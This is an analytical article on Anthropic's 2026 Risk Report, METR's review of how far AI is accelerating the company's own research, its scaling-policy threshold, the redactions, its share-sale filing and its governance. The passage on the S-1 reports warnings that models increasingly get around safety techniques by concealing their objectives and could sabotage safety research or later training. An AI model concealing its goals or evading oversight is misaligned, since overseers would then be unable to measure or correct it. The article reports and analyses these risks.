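Anthropic estimated its own speed-up in its August 2026 Risk Report, before METR published a figure. The report has a redacted public version and a private version that METR read during its eleven weeks at the company. Anthropic described the speed-up differently in the two versions.

### Three accounts of the same speed-up

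According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR gave the third account on 5 November, in its review of the Risk Report. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it would previously have made in 23.6 months. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

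Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, more than forty times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2. But 1.97 comes from a single indicator, and Anthropic had some reason to think its own estimate was too high, so METR's calculation doesn't prove that the company had doubled its pace by July.

Anthropic's public sentence is defensible as a best guess, but it is a misleading summary of what the company believed, because "not yet" rules out something Anthropic privately considered plausible. METR's criticism that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration therefore seems fair. METR concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is close to what Anthropic had written in private.

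Despite the omission, some evidence of the acceleration was public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated research. Anthropic had also disclosed an unreleased model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, and had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to Axios, the company was not slowing development broadly. A month later, Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

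*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on LessWrong, points to a section of the public version in which Anthropic showed its models' capabilities growing faster than a straight line but concluded that the pace had not doubled. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for the 186 pages, almost all of them new to him. He had been sceptical of such reports, but thought Anthropic had disclosed a lot voluntarily, some of it alarming. His praise assumed that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

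METR's review partly supports that assumption. METR saw the private version and still agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so Anthropic does not seem to have concealed an immediate danger. But Anthropic left out of the public version its admission that it might already have passed a threshold it had set for itself.

Confidentiality does not explain this omission well. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review too, and in November it let METR publish both the 1.97 figure and the sentence about exceeding 2. Anthropic may have been more cautious in August, but a rival could not have copied any technique from the words "plausible we do exceed".

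### METR's criticism of the February report

METR had criticized the same part of the previous Risk Report. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

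Much of the criticism concerned a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field.

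METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked an important possibility, that AI might substantially speed up AI research well before it could replace the researchers. METR later found roughly this at Anthropic in the autumn. It had recommended larger surveys and other evidence that would give earlier warning. Anthropic's evidence seems to have improved, since by August the private Risk Report contained indicators from which METR could calculate an acceleration factor. In both reviews, METR agreed with the company about the level of risk but disagreed with how it had presented its case.

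### What counts as "dramatic acceleration"

The difference between "just under 2" and "2" would hardly matter if Anthropic had not made 2 a threshold. The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July. Anthropic will consider it met in either of two situations:

1. Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5.
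2. The pace of AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI R&D.

The speed-up concerns the second situation, for which Anthropic set two conditions:

- **Doubling.** Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
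- **Cause.** It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity. A continuation of the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates doubling with a hypothetical company that, in a normal year, uses 3 times as much training compute and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the company makes two normal years of progress in one. Because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

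A doubling would count if it is plausible that AI caused a substantial part of it. A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen would also count.

Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. It revised the wording in April and again in July, one week before the date to which the August report's judgments apply. The July revision probably did not decide the result, although its timing invites suspicion. It mainly excluded cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing and would be much slower still without AI, whereas Anthropic's own progress was speeding up. The company published the change and its reasons.

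### What crossing the threshold would require

Crossing the threshold would most clearly affect disclosure, and would not usually oblige Anthropic to slow down. A model past the threshold counts as "highly capable", and if a Risk Report on such a model has significant redactions, Anthropic must get at least one outside review. It must give the reviewers everything except what it has to withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days and to judge whether the redactions balance its legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency.

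Anthropic put its acceleration below 2 in August, so it did not have to commission that review. It let METR do one anyway, but METR published it about twelve weeks after the Risk Report. Under the 30-day schedule, the public might have learned about the 1.97 figure around mid-September, when Amodei published his essay and well before investors had to decide whether to buy shares.

Anthropic has also planned precautions for this level of capability. It would run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, misbehaving insiders and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It would also test its models systematically for misalignment. Many of these plans come from a safety roadmap that Anthropic describes as a set of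 public goals rather than hard commitments.

The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development or deployment in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their safety. In other cases, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

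Amodei argues that a company slowing down alone merely loses its place, but in the first commitment Anthropic accepts that a developer with a secure lead can wait. Anthropic could be well ahead and still not meet the policy's condition, because "clear evidence" about competitors' secret work is hard to obtain, and OpenAI's chief scientist had said in September that his company's models would soon be able to improve themselves.

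The original policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. When Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace.

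### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

METR called it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. On 6 November Cotra wrote, giving her own opinion and not METR's, that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic had written in its amended S-1 that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's judgment and Cotra's can both be right, because hers covers three more months of progress.

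Passing the threshold is also compatible with a low risk of catastrophe, because a model can speed up research before it can do other dangerous things, such as help with weapons. Anthropic chose AI R&D as a warning sign because faster AI progress could bring those dangers much sooner.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so the condition that AI contributed substantially looks fairly easy to meet. It is harder to tell whether progress has doubled against both baselines.

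METR's overall judgment that Anthropic is progressing at "about twice" its past pace is right at the policy's threshold. But METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the past pace, and progress in that period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic once progressed faster over three generations of models, the policy requires using that faster rate as the baseline, which would put the current pace at less than "about twice" the baseline.

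The other baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI, so the comparison depends on how much AI contributes. The table gives a rough estimate of that contribution. Neither METR nor Anthropic published this calculation, which applies METR's 80% to three possible values of the total factor.

| Total acceleration factor | AI's part, if causes add up | AI's part, if causes multiply |
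|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

If the causes of the speedup add up, AI's 80% share of the increase multiplies the old pace by 1.72 when the total speedup is 1.9, METR's main benchmark estimate. If the causes multiply, AI's factor is the total raised to the power of 0.8, or about 1.67. At a total speedup of 3, AI's factor is 2.6 if the causes add up and about 2.4 if they multiply. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to be 2.25 if the causes add up and about 2.4 if they multiply.

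Dividing the current pace by the pace without AI is closer to the policy's wording. If the causes' effects multiply, the results are the same as in the table. If they add, the result is 1.6 for a total of 1.9, which would still put Anthropic below the threshold, and 2.1 for a total of 3, which would still put it above.

This leaves the question open. METR said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it, and the 80% is a subjective estimate. The policy does not specify how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI rather than other causes. Cotra's summary of the threshold mentions only the historical baseline, which makes her conclusion easier to reach, and even on that baseline 1.9 is slightly below 2. The public evidence is consistent with METR's "plausible", but Cotra's verdict and Anthropic's "not yet" were both firmer than it allows.

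Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. McCandlish defended the redactions on X. The two must share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold Anthropic to its public purpose. An outside reviewer can publicly criticize the decision but cannot overrule it.

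### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose whether a finding depended on the missing material, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

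Anthropic said it withheld the material because it "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is serious and consistent with Amodei's call to slow down. If Anthropic has found better ways to train models, publishing them would help every rival go faster. Even a figure published without the method behind it can help a competitor, because learning that a line of research worked shows it where to use its own computing power.

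Withholding these details also protects Anthropic's business. A company would keep its best methods from competitors whether or not it thought sharing them was dangerous, so outsiders cannot tell what motivated a particular redaction or check whether it was necessary. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

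The missing evidence matters most for explaining what caused the speed-up. METR could publish its benchmark estimate of how much Anthropic's progress accelerated, but outsiders cannot see some of the evidence behind its view that AI is now the main reason. Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress that might help show whether, as nostalgebraist suggests, the company mostly caught up with a training technique OpenAI already used.

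Because outsiders lack this information, legislators may have to decide whether AI development needs limits before they know whether AI has started to speed up its own development, and the people who would bear the risk cannot judge it for themselves.

Anthropic's employees provide some check on what it publishes, but the July policy leaves fewer of them able to compare the full private Risk Reports with the public versions. Anthropic previously had to share fully unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was so sensitive that a growing company should restrict it further.

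Anthropic deserves credit for the access it gave METR, which called the access "unprecedented" and kept sole control of its own methods and conclusions. If METR's description is right, no other developer had given outsiders as much access to its internal data on AI R&D, so outsiders probably know less about the pace at OpenAI or Google. Without that access, METR could not have drawn on the private Risk Report to criticise the public one. But the access does not justify every redaction, and Anthropic still controlled how much of the evidence reached the public.

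### The proposal for a subpoena

The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require it to hand over documents or give testimony. Mowshowitz endorsed her proposal and wanted Congress to see everything Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject, as well as METR's full report.

The proposal addresses much of Anthropic's stated objection. Congress does not train AI models, so letting a committee read the evidence in private would not speed up a competitor. Members could question METR about the 80%, or hire experts to test the explanation about training techniques, and then publish their conclusions without the technical details. For the same reason, Anthropic's refusal in December to give the unredacted report to a committee of the British Parliament is hard to defend, unless the company expected a leak.

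A leak is a real possibility. Members of Congress and their staff are not bound by the confidentiality agreements that Anthropic's reviewers accept, and a committee may choose to release what it obtains. Some of the material might then reach rivals, including foreign ones. Anthropic could reduce this risk by offering Congress a supervised reading of the report, with no copies, before Congress compelled it to hand the report over.

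METR could write its report because Anthropic let it in, so a subpoena aimed only at Anthropic might also convince rivals that it is safest never to invite an evaluator. Congress could avoid rewarding secrecy by demanding the same records from OpenAI, Google and the other leading developers, whether or not they have let an evaluator in.

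## What the share-sale filing says about slowing down

While METR was finishing its work at Anthropic, the company described its AI development to investors in its S-1, which it amended a week later. Both versions are relevant to whether Anthropic meant to slow down, because a slowdown could reduce its revenue, and a company selling shares has to disclose what might lower their value.

### Risk factors as evidence

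Much of what Anthropic told investors about the dangers of fast progress is in the "Risk Factors", the section of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong. Anthropic's section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Because Quantinuum's section is also long, the length of Anthropic's is weak evidence of unusual candour.

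Companies write risk factors partly to limit their liability. If the shares fall after a disaster, buyers may sue and argue that the company hid the danger, and having warned them is a good defence. Lawyers therefore include dangers they consider remote. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but investors can infer very little from the warning about how likely the company thinks those risks are.

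Statements of present fact deserve more trust, because the company can be sued over false ones. A change between versions of the filing is also informative, because someone decided the first wording was no longer enough.

One of the filing's statements of present fact is that Anthropic's models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Anthropic had published figures to that effect in June, but the filing made it liable for the claim.

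Anthropic said that misaligned models working inside the company could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. In a passage quoted by Carpenter (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, it said a flaw in one version of Claude could pass into the next, "compounding across successive versions". Nolan adds that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

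This is close to the reasoning in Amodei's September essay, where he feared self-improving systems could outpace people's ability to control them. In the S-1, Anthropic warned of a much milder consequence, that its ability to deploy the best models "could be adversely affected". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

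An S-1 exists to inform investors, so it was normal for Anthropic to write it for them. But Chakravorti's complaint still matters for pace. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the public would bear much of any loss beyond that. People who receive all the profit from going faster but bear only part of the risk will tend to prefer a faster pace than the public would.

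### "Closing the loop"

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a close reading of the S-1, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), two days after Anthropic filed it. He concluded that pacing the frontier is "not something they will do on their own", apart from letting in embedded evaluators. He also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

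His conclusion about pacing agrees with the condition Anthropic set in June, that others must slow down too. Unsurprisingly, Anthropic did not promise more than that to prospective investors.

As a prediction, though, the conclusion was too strong. The training delay that Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus did not depend on its rivals, and about a month after Mowshowitz wrote, Amodei announced further steps by Anthropic alone. In October the company was unwilling to commit to slowing down alone, but it had not ruled it out. The lack of a promise in a prospectus is also weak evidence of intent, because a company that makes such a promise risks a lawsuit if it changes its mind.

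The claim about closing the loop is harder to assess because it could mean two things. Anthropic might believe that it *could* fall behind if rivals automate their research first. Almost any AI company would list that risk, and it is a reason to want everyone to slow down together. Or Anthropic might expect to fail as a business unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which case slowing down that work would threaten the company's survival.

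The warnings that Nolan and Carpenter quote support only the weaker claim. Anthropic already uses its models to build their successors, and it told investors that failing to manage the risks could hurt its products. "Will lose" is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, and companies normally write about what could happen when they discuss competition. Attributing the weaker claim to Anthropic seems safer.

Even so, that claim is in tension with the September essay, in which Amodei wrote that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, if at all. A company that presents AI-built AI as central to its business has more or less decided to pursue it, at least while its rivals continue. Amodei can consistently want a rule that stops everyone and compete hard until there is one. But investors who bought shares because of the plan to build AI with AI have a reason to oppose the rule.

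### The sentence added on 2 November

In its October S-1, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred", as Carpenter quotes it. Anthropic had already acknowledged such an acceleration in August and again in September.

US courts have sometimes found that a company misled investors by describing something as only a possibility when it knew it had already happened. Anthropic has a fair defence, because its earlier statements were public and the warning could refer to a further, larger acceleration. Still, an investor who read only that sentence would have thought of acceleration as a future risk.

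A week later, Anthropic added more specific language to the risk factors in its amended S-1, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This is the acceleration threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it ties to a doubling of the pace of progress.

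METR published its reports three days later. The table shows what the public, including investors, could read about the pace at each point.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What readers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public version of Anthropic's Risk Report | AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | S-1 | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
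| 2 November | Amended S-1 | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | Progress was about twice as fast as before, and the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 18 November | Pricing of the shares | Investors learned the offer price |

The amended S-1 was closer to METR's view than Anthropic's public statement in August. But the word "imminently" implies that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold, while both METR and, in private, Anthropic had thought it plausible that the company already had. "May already have met, or may imminently meet" would have better summarized what Anthropic believed.

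It is unclear why Anthropic added the sentence when it did. Rijo explains that a first amendment usually answers comments from the SEC's staff or updates the accounts, and that this one updated the accounts, but a new sentence about a safety policy is not part of the accounts. METR had finished its work four days earlier, and Anthropic could redact METR's text before publication, so it very likely knew what METR would publish. A lawyer would have wanted the warning in the prospectus before then. Anthropic's internal forecasts may also have changed, which would fit the reason it gave.

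Anthropic's sentence and METR's reports were both public before the shares were priced, so Anthropic did not hide the acceleration while selling shares. The fairer criticism is that it described the acceleration more cautiously to investors than it had in private, and gave specifics only shortly before an outsider did.

Anthropic said little outside the prospectus. It announced the S-1 in a few sentences, mostly about where to get a copy. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic published the announcement under the rules on what companies may communicate before an offering. Those rules cannot explain all of its silence about pace, because Anthropic's Sam McCandlish posted at length about METR's findings while the registration was pending.

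### The political price of safety positions

Anthropic also warned investors about a conflict with the government that its principles had caused. The company had refused to give the government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

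Anthropic challenged the designation. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company and ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It said customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

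Anthropic's refusal of the government's terms is evidence against the view that its safety warnings are only advertising. If the company just wanted to seem powerful and responsible, it could have issued the same warnings and accepted the terms. It chose instead to lose a very large customer, and other customers may follow. Its disclosure of the dispute isn't further evidence, because it had to tell investors.

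However, the dispute is about what customers may do with Claude, so it shows that Anthropic will accept losses for some of its principles, but not that it would accept them to slow down. Goodwill from employees and from customers who dislike the government's demands may also offset some of those losses. The advertising theory could still be true in a weaker form, in which publicity is one motive among several.

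The prospectus also doesn't sound much like a sales pitch based on fear. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies, which rarely mention the end of humanity, while Mowshowitz was comparing the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people had said. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

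Anthropic played down fear of AI in the one document that every buyer was supposed to read, which is odd if such fear helps sell shares. Its lawyers may have insisted, or it may have thought investors would prefer a normal company. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic had downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which suggests that at least some investors would have seen those sacrifices as a drawback.

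### Why computing contracts make slowing down expensive

Anthropic's amended S-1 gave investors the first full figure for its spending commitments, which the October version had left blank. Rijo reports about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

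Anthropic signed some of these contracts after it called for a slowdown, since the total includes agreements made after 30 September. Its commitment to Google's cloud business also rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings, although this could be an updated figure for an existing contract. The contracts signed after the call weaken the defence that Anthropic placed its orders before it, though the total does not separate capacity for serving customers from capacity for training.

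Long contracts make a slowdown expensive because the company pays for the computers whether or not it needs them. As an invented example, suppose a company has revenue of 100, computing costs of 60 and other costs of 30, for a profit of 10. Suppose it then slows down and loses some customers to rivals, and its other costs and its need for computing fall in proportion to its revenue. The table compares the case where it can't cancel any of its computing contracts with the case where it can cancel a quarter of them.

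| Revenue | Profit if it can cancel nothing | Profit if it can cancel a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 |
| 60 | −18 | −3 |

If a modest slowdown cuts revenue by 10%, the company that can't cancel any contracts loses 70% of its profit, while the one that can cancel a quarter of them loses only 10%. If a deep slowdown cuts revenue by 40%, both companies make a loss.

Anthropic's position is probably worse than that of the more flexible company. About $213.8 billion of its commitments, or 24%, are subject to termination rights or to conditions that are still unmet, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor note that collects figures from CNBC, Reuters and others. The other $681.6 billion or so is firmer. Some of the unmet conditions depend on the suppliers, who may still have to find financing or facilities, and Anthropic cannot cancel a contract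 just because a supplier might fail to build a data centre. So Anthropic could get out of at most 24% of its commitments through these provisions, and probably less.

The payments are spread over many years, which makes a short slowdown easier to afford. AdValorem puts the amount due in the twelve months after 30 September at $69.8 billion, about a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. To pay that from revenue, it would have to keep growing until its revenue was over 50% above the third-quarter rate, and it has other costs besides computing.

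But Anthropic has a large reserve. At the end of June it held $112 billion in cash and equivalents and $19 billion in short-term investments (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*). The share sale added about $79 billion, bringing the total to around $210 billion, three times what the computing contracts require in the first year.

A brief slowdown that kept revenue flat for one quarter would cost Anthropic roughly $8 billion in revenue that quarter, or less than 4% of its reserve. This assumes revenue would otherwise have grown 47%, as it did from the second quarter to the third. Anthropic would lose more in later quarters, because growth would resume from a lower base. But revenue would probably keep growing even if the next model were late, since customers could still buy more of the current ones.

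Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is consistent with this picture. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation-matching program. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Computing on short-term contracts costs significantly more than comparable capacity on long ones, so if Anthropic was using some of the short-term capacity to train models, training more slowly could have saved money at first.

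These figures support the critics' premise that Anthropic could afford a modest slowdown. They also suggest that a stop of several years would ruin the company unless suppliers agreed to new terms or customers kept buying more and more of its older models. Each new contract for computers makes a slowdown more expensive and shortens the one Anthropic could afford. The contracts are therefore in tension with Amodei's call to slow down, even if Anthropic meant both.

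Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes The Register on how much Anthropic depends for its computing on companies that are also its customers and competitors. Google, for instance, would still collect Anthropic's payments if Anthropic slowed down, and could spend them on its own models.

Anthropic might try to resell the computing capacity it no longer needed, if its contracts allowed it. That would work best if Anthropic slowed down alone, because its rivals would still want the capacity, but they would use it to go faster. If everyone slowed down together, as Amodei proposes, there would be far fewer buyers. An agreement among the leading developers would therefore have to deal with their existing computing contracts as well as how fast they train their models.

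### Who could order a slowdown

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides control among several classes of shares and gives public shareholders very little direct power to hinder a slowdown. Critics had feared before the listing that these shareholders would make it harder for Anthropic to slow down.

| Who holds the shares | Voting power | What it means for a slowdown |
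|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of some directors | They can outvote all other shareholders combined |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through Class T | Generally elects and removes a majority of the board | It can choose directors who favour a slowdown |
| Employees other than the founders, through Class E | Votes on certain limited matters | They have no general say over pace |
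| The public and other holders of Class A | One vote per share | They cannot win a general vote against the founders |
| Mainly business partners, through Class N | None, except where the law requires it | They cannot vote to stop a slowdown or demand one |

As chief executive, Amodei could order a slowdown if the board did not object. A majority of directors could also instruct him to slow down, or replace him if he refused. The trust cannot set the pace of training directly, but it could replace directors until a majority was willing to order a slowdown. The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not apply to the directors the trust elects, so their votes alone do not give them control of the board.

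Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. He sees the trust as more of a good-governance body than an AI safety body.

This limit matters because the founders and employees, who could overrule the trust if it tried to force a costly slowdown, would have the most to lose financially. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with expertise in fields including AI safety and national security. The founders' and employees' special voting shares carry no right to profits, but both groups have other holdings worth a great deal. They might still support a slowdown, since many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI.

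When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that the main mechanisms of corporate law "push directors to prioritize the financial interests of stockholders". It thought this was a particular problem when a company's activities impose costs on people who never agreed to them, as pollution does. If Amodei's warning is right, rapid AI development would be such a case, so decisions about pace are a good test of whether the trust serves its purpose.

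Similar arrangements have a poor record. Fortune (2026) counted three companies that had ever given guardians of their mission the power to override investors. One had ended in "spectacular failure", another had "already melted down once", and Anthropic was the third. Fortune was discussing *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. Two cases are too few to predict what will happen at Anthropic, but they are a reason not to assume the trust will work under pressure.

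Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors more room to choose safety over profit. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Directors could defend accepting lower profits for a slower, safer pace as part of this duty. But the duty doesn't require them to slow down, and they could instead conclude that staying at the frontier serves humanity best, which is roughly what Amodei believes.

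Anthropic warned buyers that its structure may make it difficult for shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Kedrosky put it more bluntly in a heading, "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control". Sharma asked whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. They probably would, because angry shareholders could lower the share price by selling but would struggle to vote them out.

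A lower share price could still hurt Anthropic and its employees, because the company may need to raise more money to pay for its computing contracts and much of its employees' wealth is in its shares. The founders would feel that pressure every day, but they would keep their votes. They, the board and the trust would still have the legal power to slow down, so Anthropic could not say that its new shareholders forced it to keep its pace.

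The same structure protects Anthropic from investors who want it to be more careful. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller who asked the company to delay its share sale, could not have forced a slowdown even if the city's stake were far larger. The government is the main outside party that could force one, and Nolan includes possible nationalization among the political risks Anthropic disclosed.

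## What Anthropic did after calling for a slowdown

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let in embedded evaluators, which he called part of a broader push on safety and alignment. Anthropic could do this alone, but the rest of his plan needed other companies and governments to agree. A fair test is therefore whether Anthropic kept that promise and what it did to bring the other steps closer. Slowing down is a higher standard than Amodei set for Anthropic in September, although he moved towards it in November.

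### Six evaluators in the office

On 15 October, just under five weeks after the call for a slowdown, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (roughly, "Anthropic gives six people from outside evaluator METR employee-level access") that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

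METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (roughly, "Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic"). But Anthropic can still make METR redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's earlier terms were worse. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November report on AI R&D.

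The subject of a METR report may therefore matter more than the formal terms. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive, and an evaluator would need that information to tell whether the company had slowed down. METR could publish a conclusion based on it, but outsiders might again have to take that conclusion on trust.

A month before the agreement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the job. His other objections, which Karpf quoted, are that METR is small and depends on Anthropic's permission.

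The October agreement resolves little of this. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but that does not address friendships. Six people among some 5,300 employees is about one for every 880. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is talking to Hugging Face. More evaluators would improve the ratio, though Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic kept its promise, but METR's access still depends on the company's consent.

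### The models Anthropic released

Anthropic kept releasing models after the September essay. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in late September, about two weeks after Amodei published. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, no later than the 17th, when Epoch AI published test results for Fable 5.2. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18.

These releases did not go against the call, which asked companies to take enough time over safeguards but did not ask them to stop training models. Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before the essay. The November models are harder to defend because Anthropic had two months to reconsider them, but a critic would still need to show that it released them before their safeguards were ready.

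### What Amodei announced in November

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still rejected a complete pause but wrote that developers had to slow down enough to get through this period safely. In the introduction, he explains why further steps are needed but mentions neither METR's finding nor the share sale. Leaving out METR's finding is a little odd, since it was the best outside evidence that his own company had sped up.

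He then proposed principles for a US law and listed the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. He presented those steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh.

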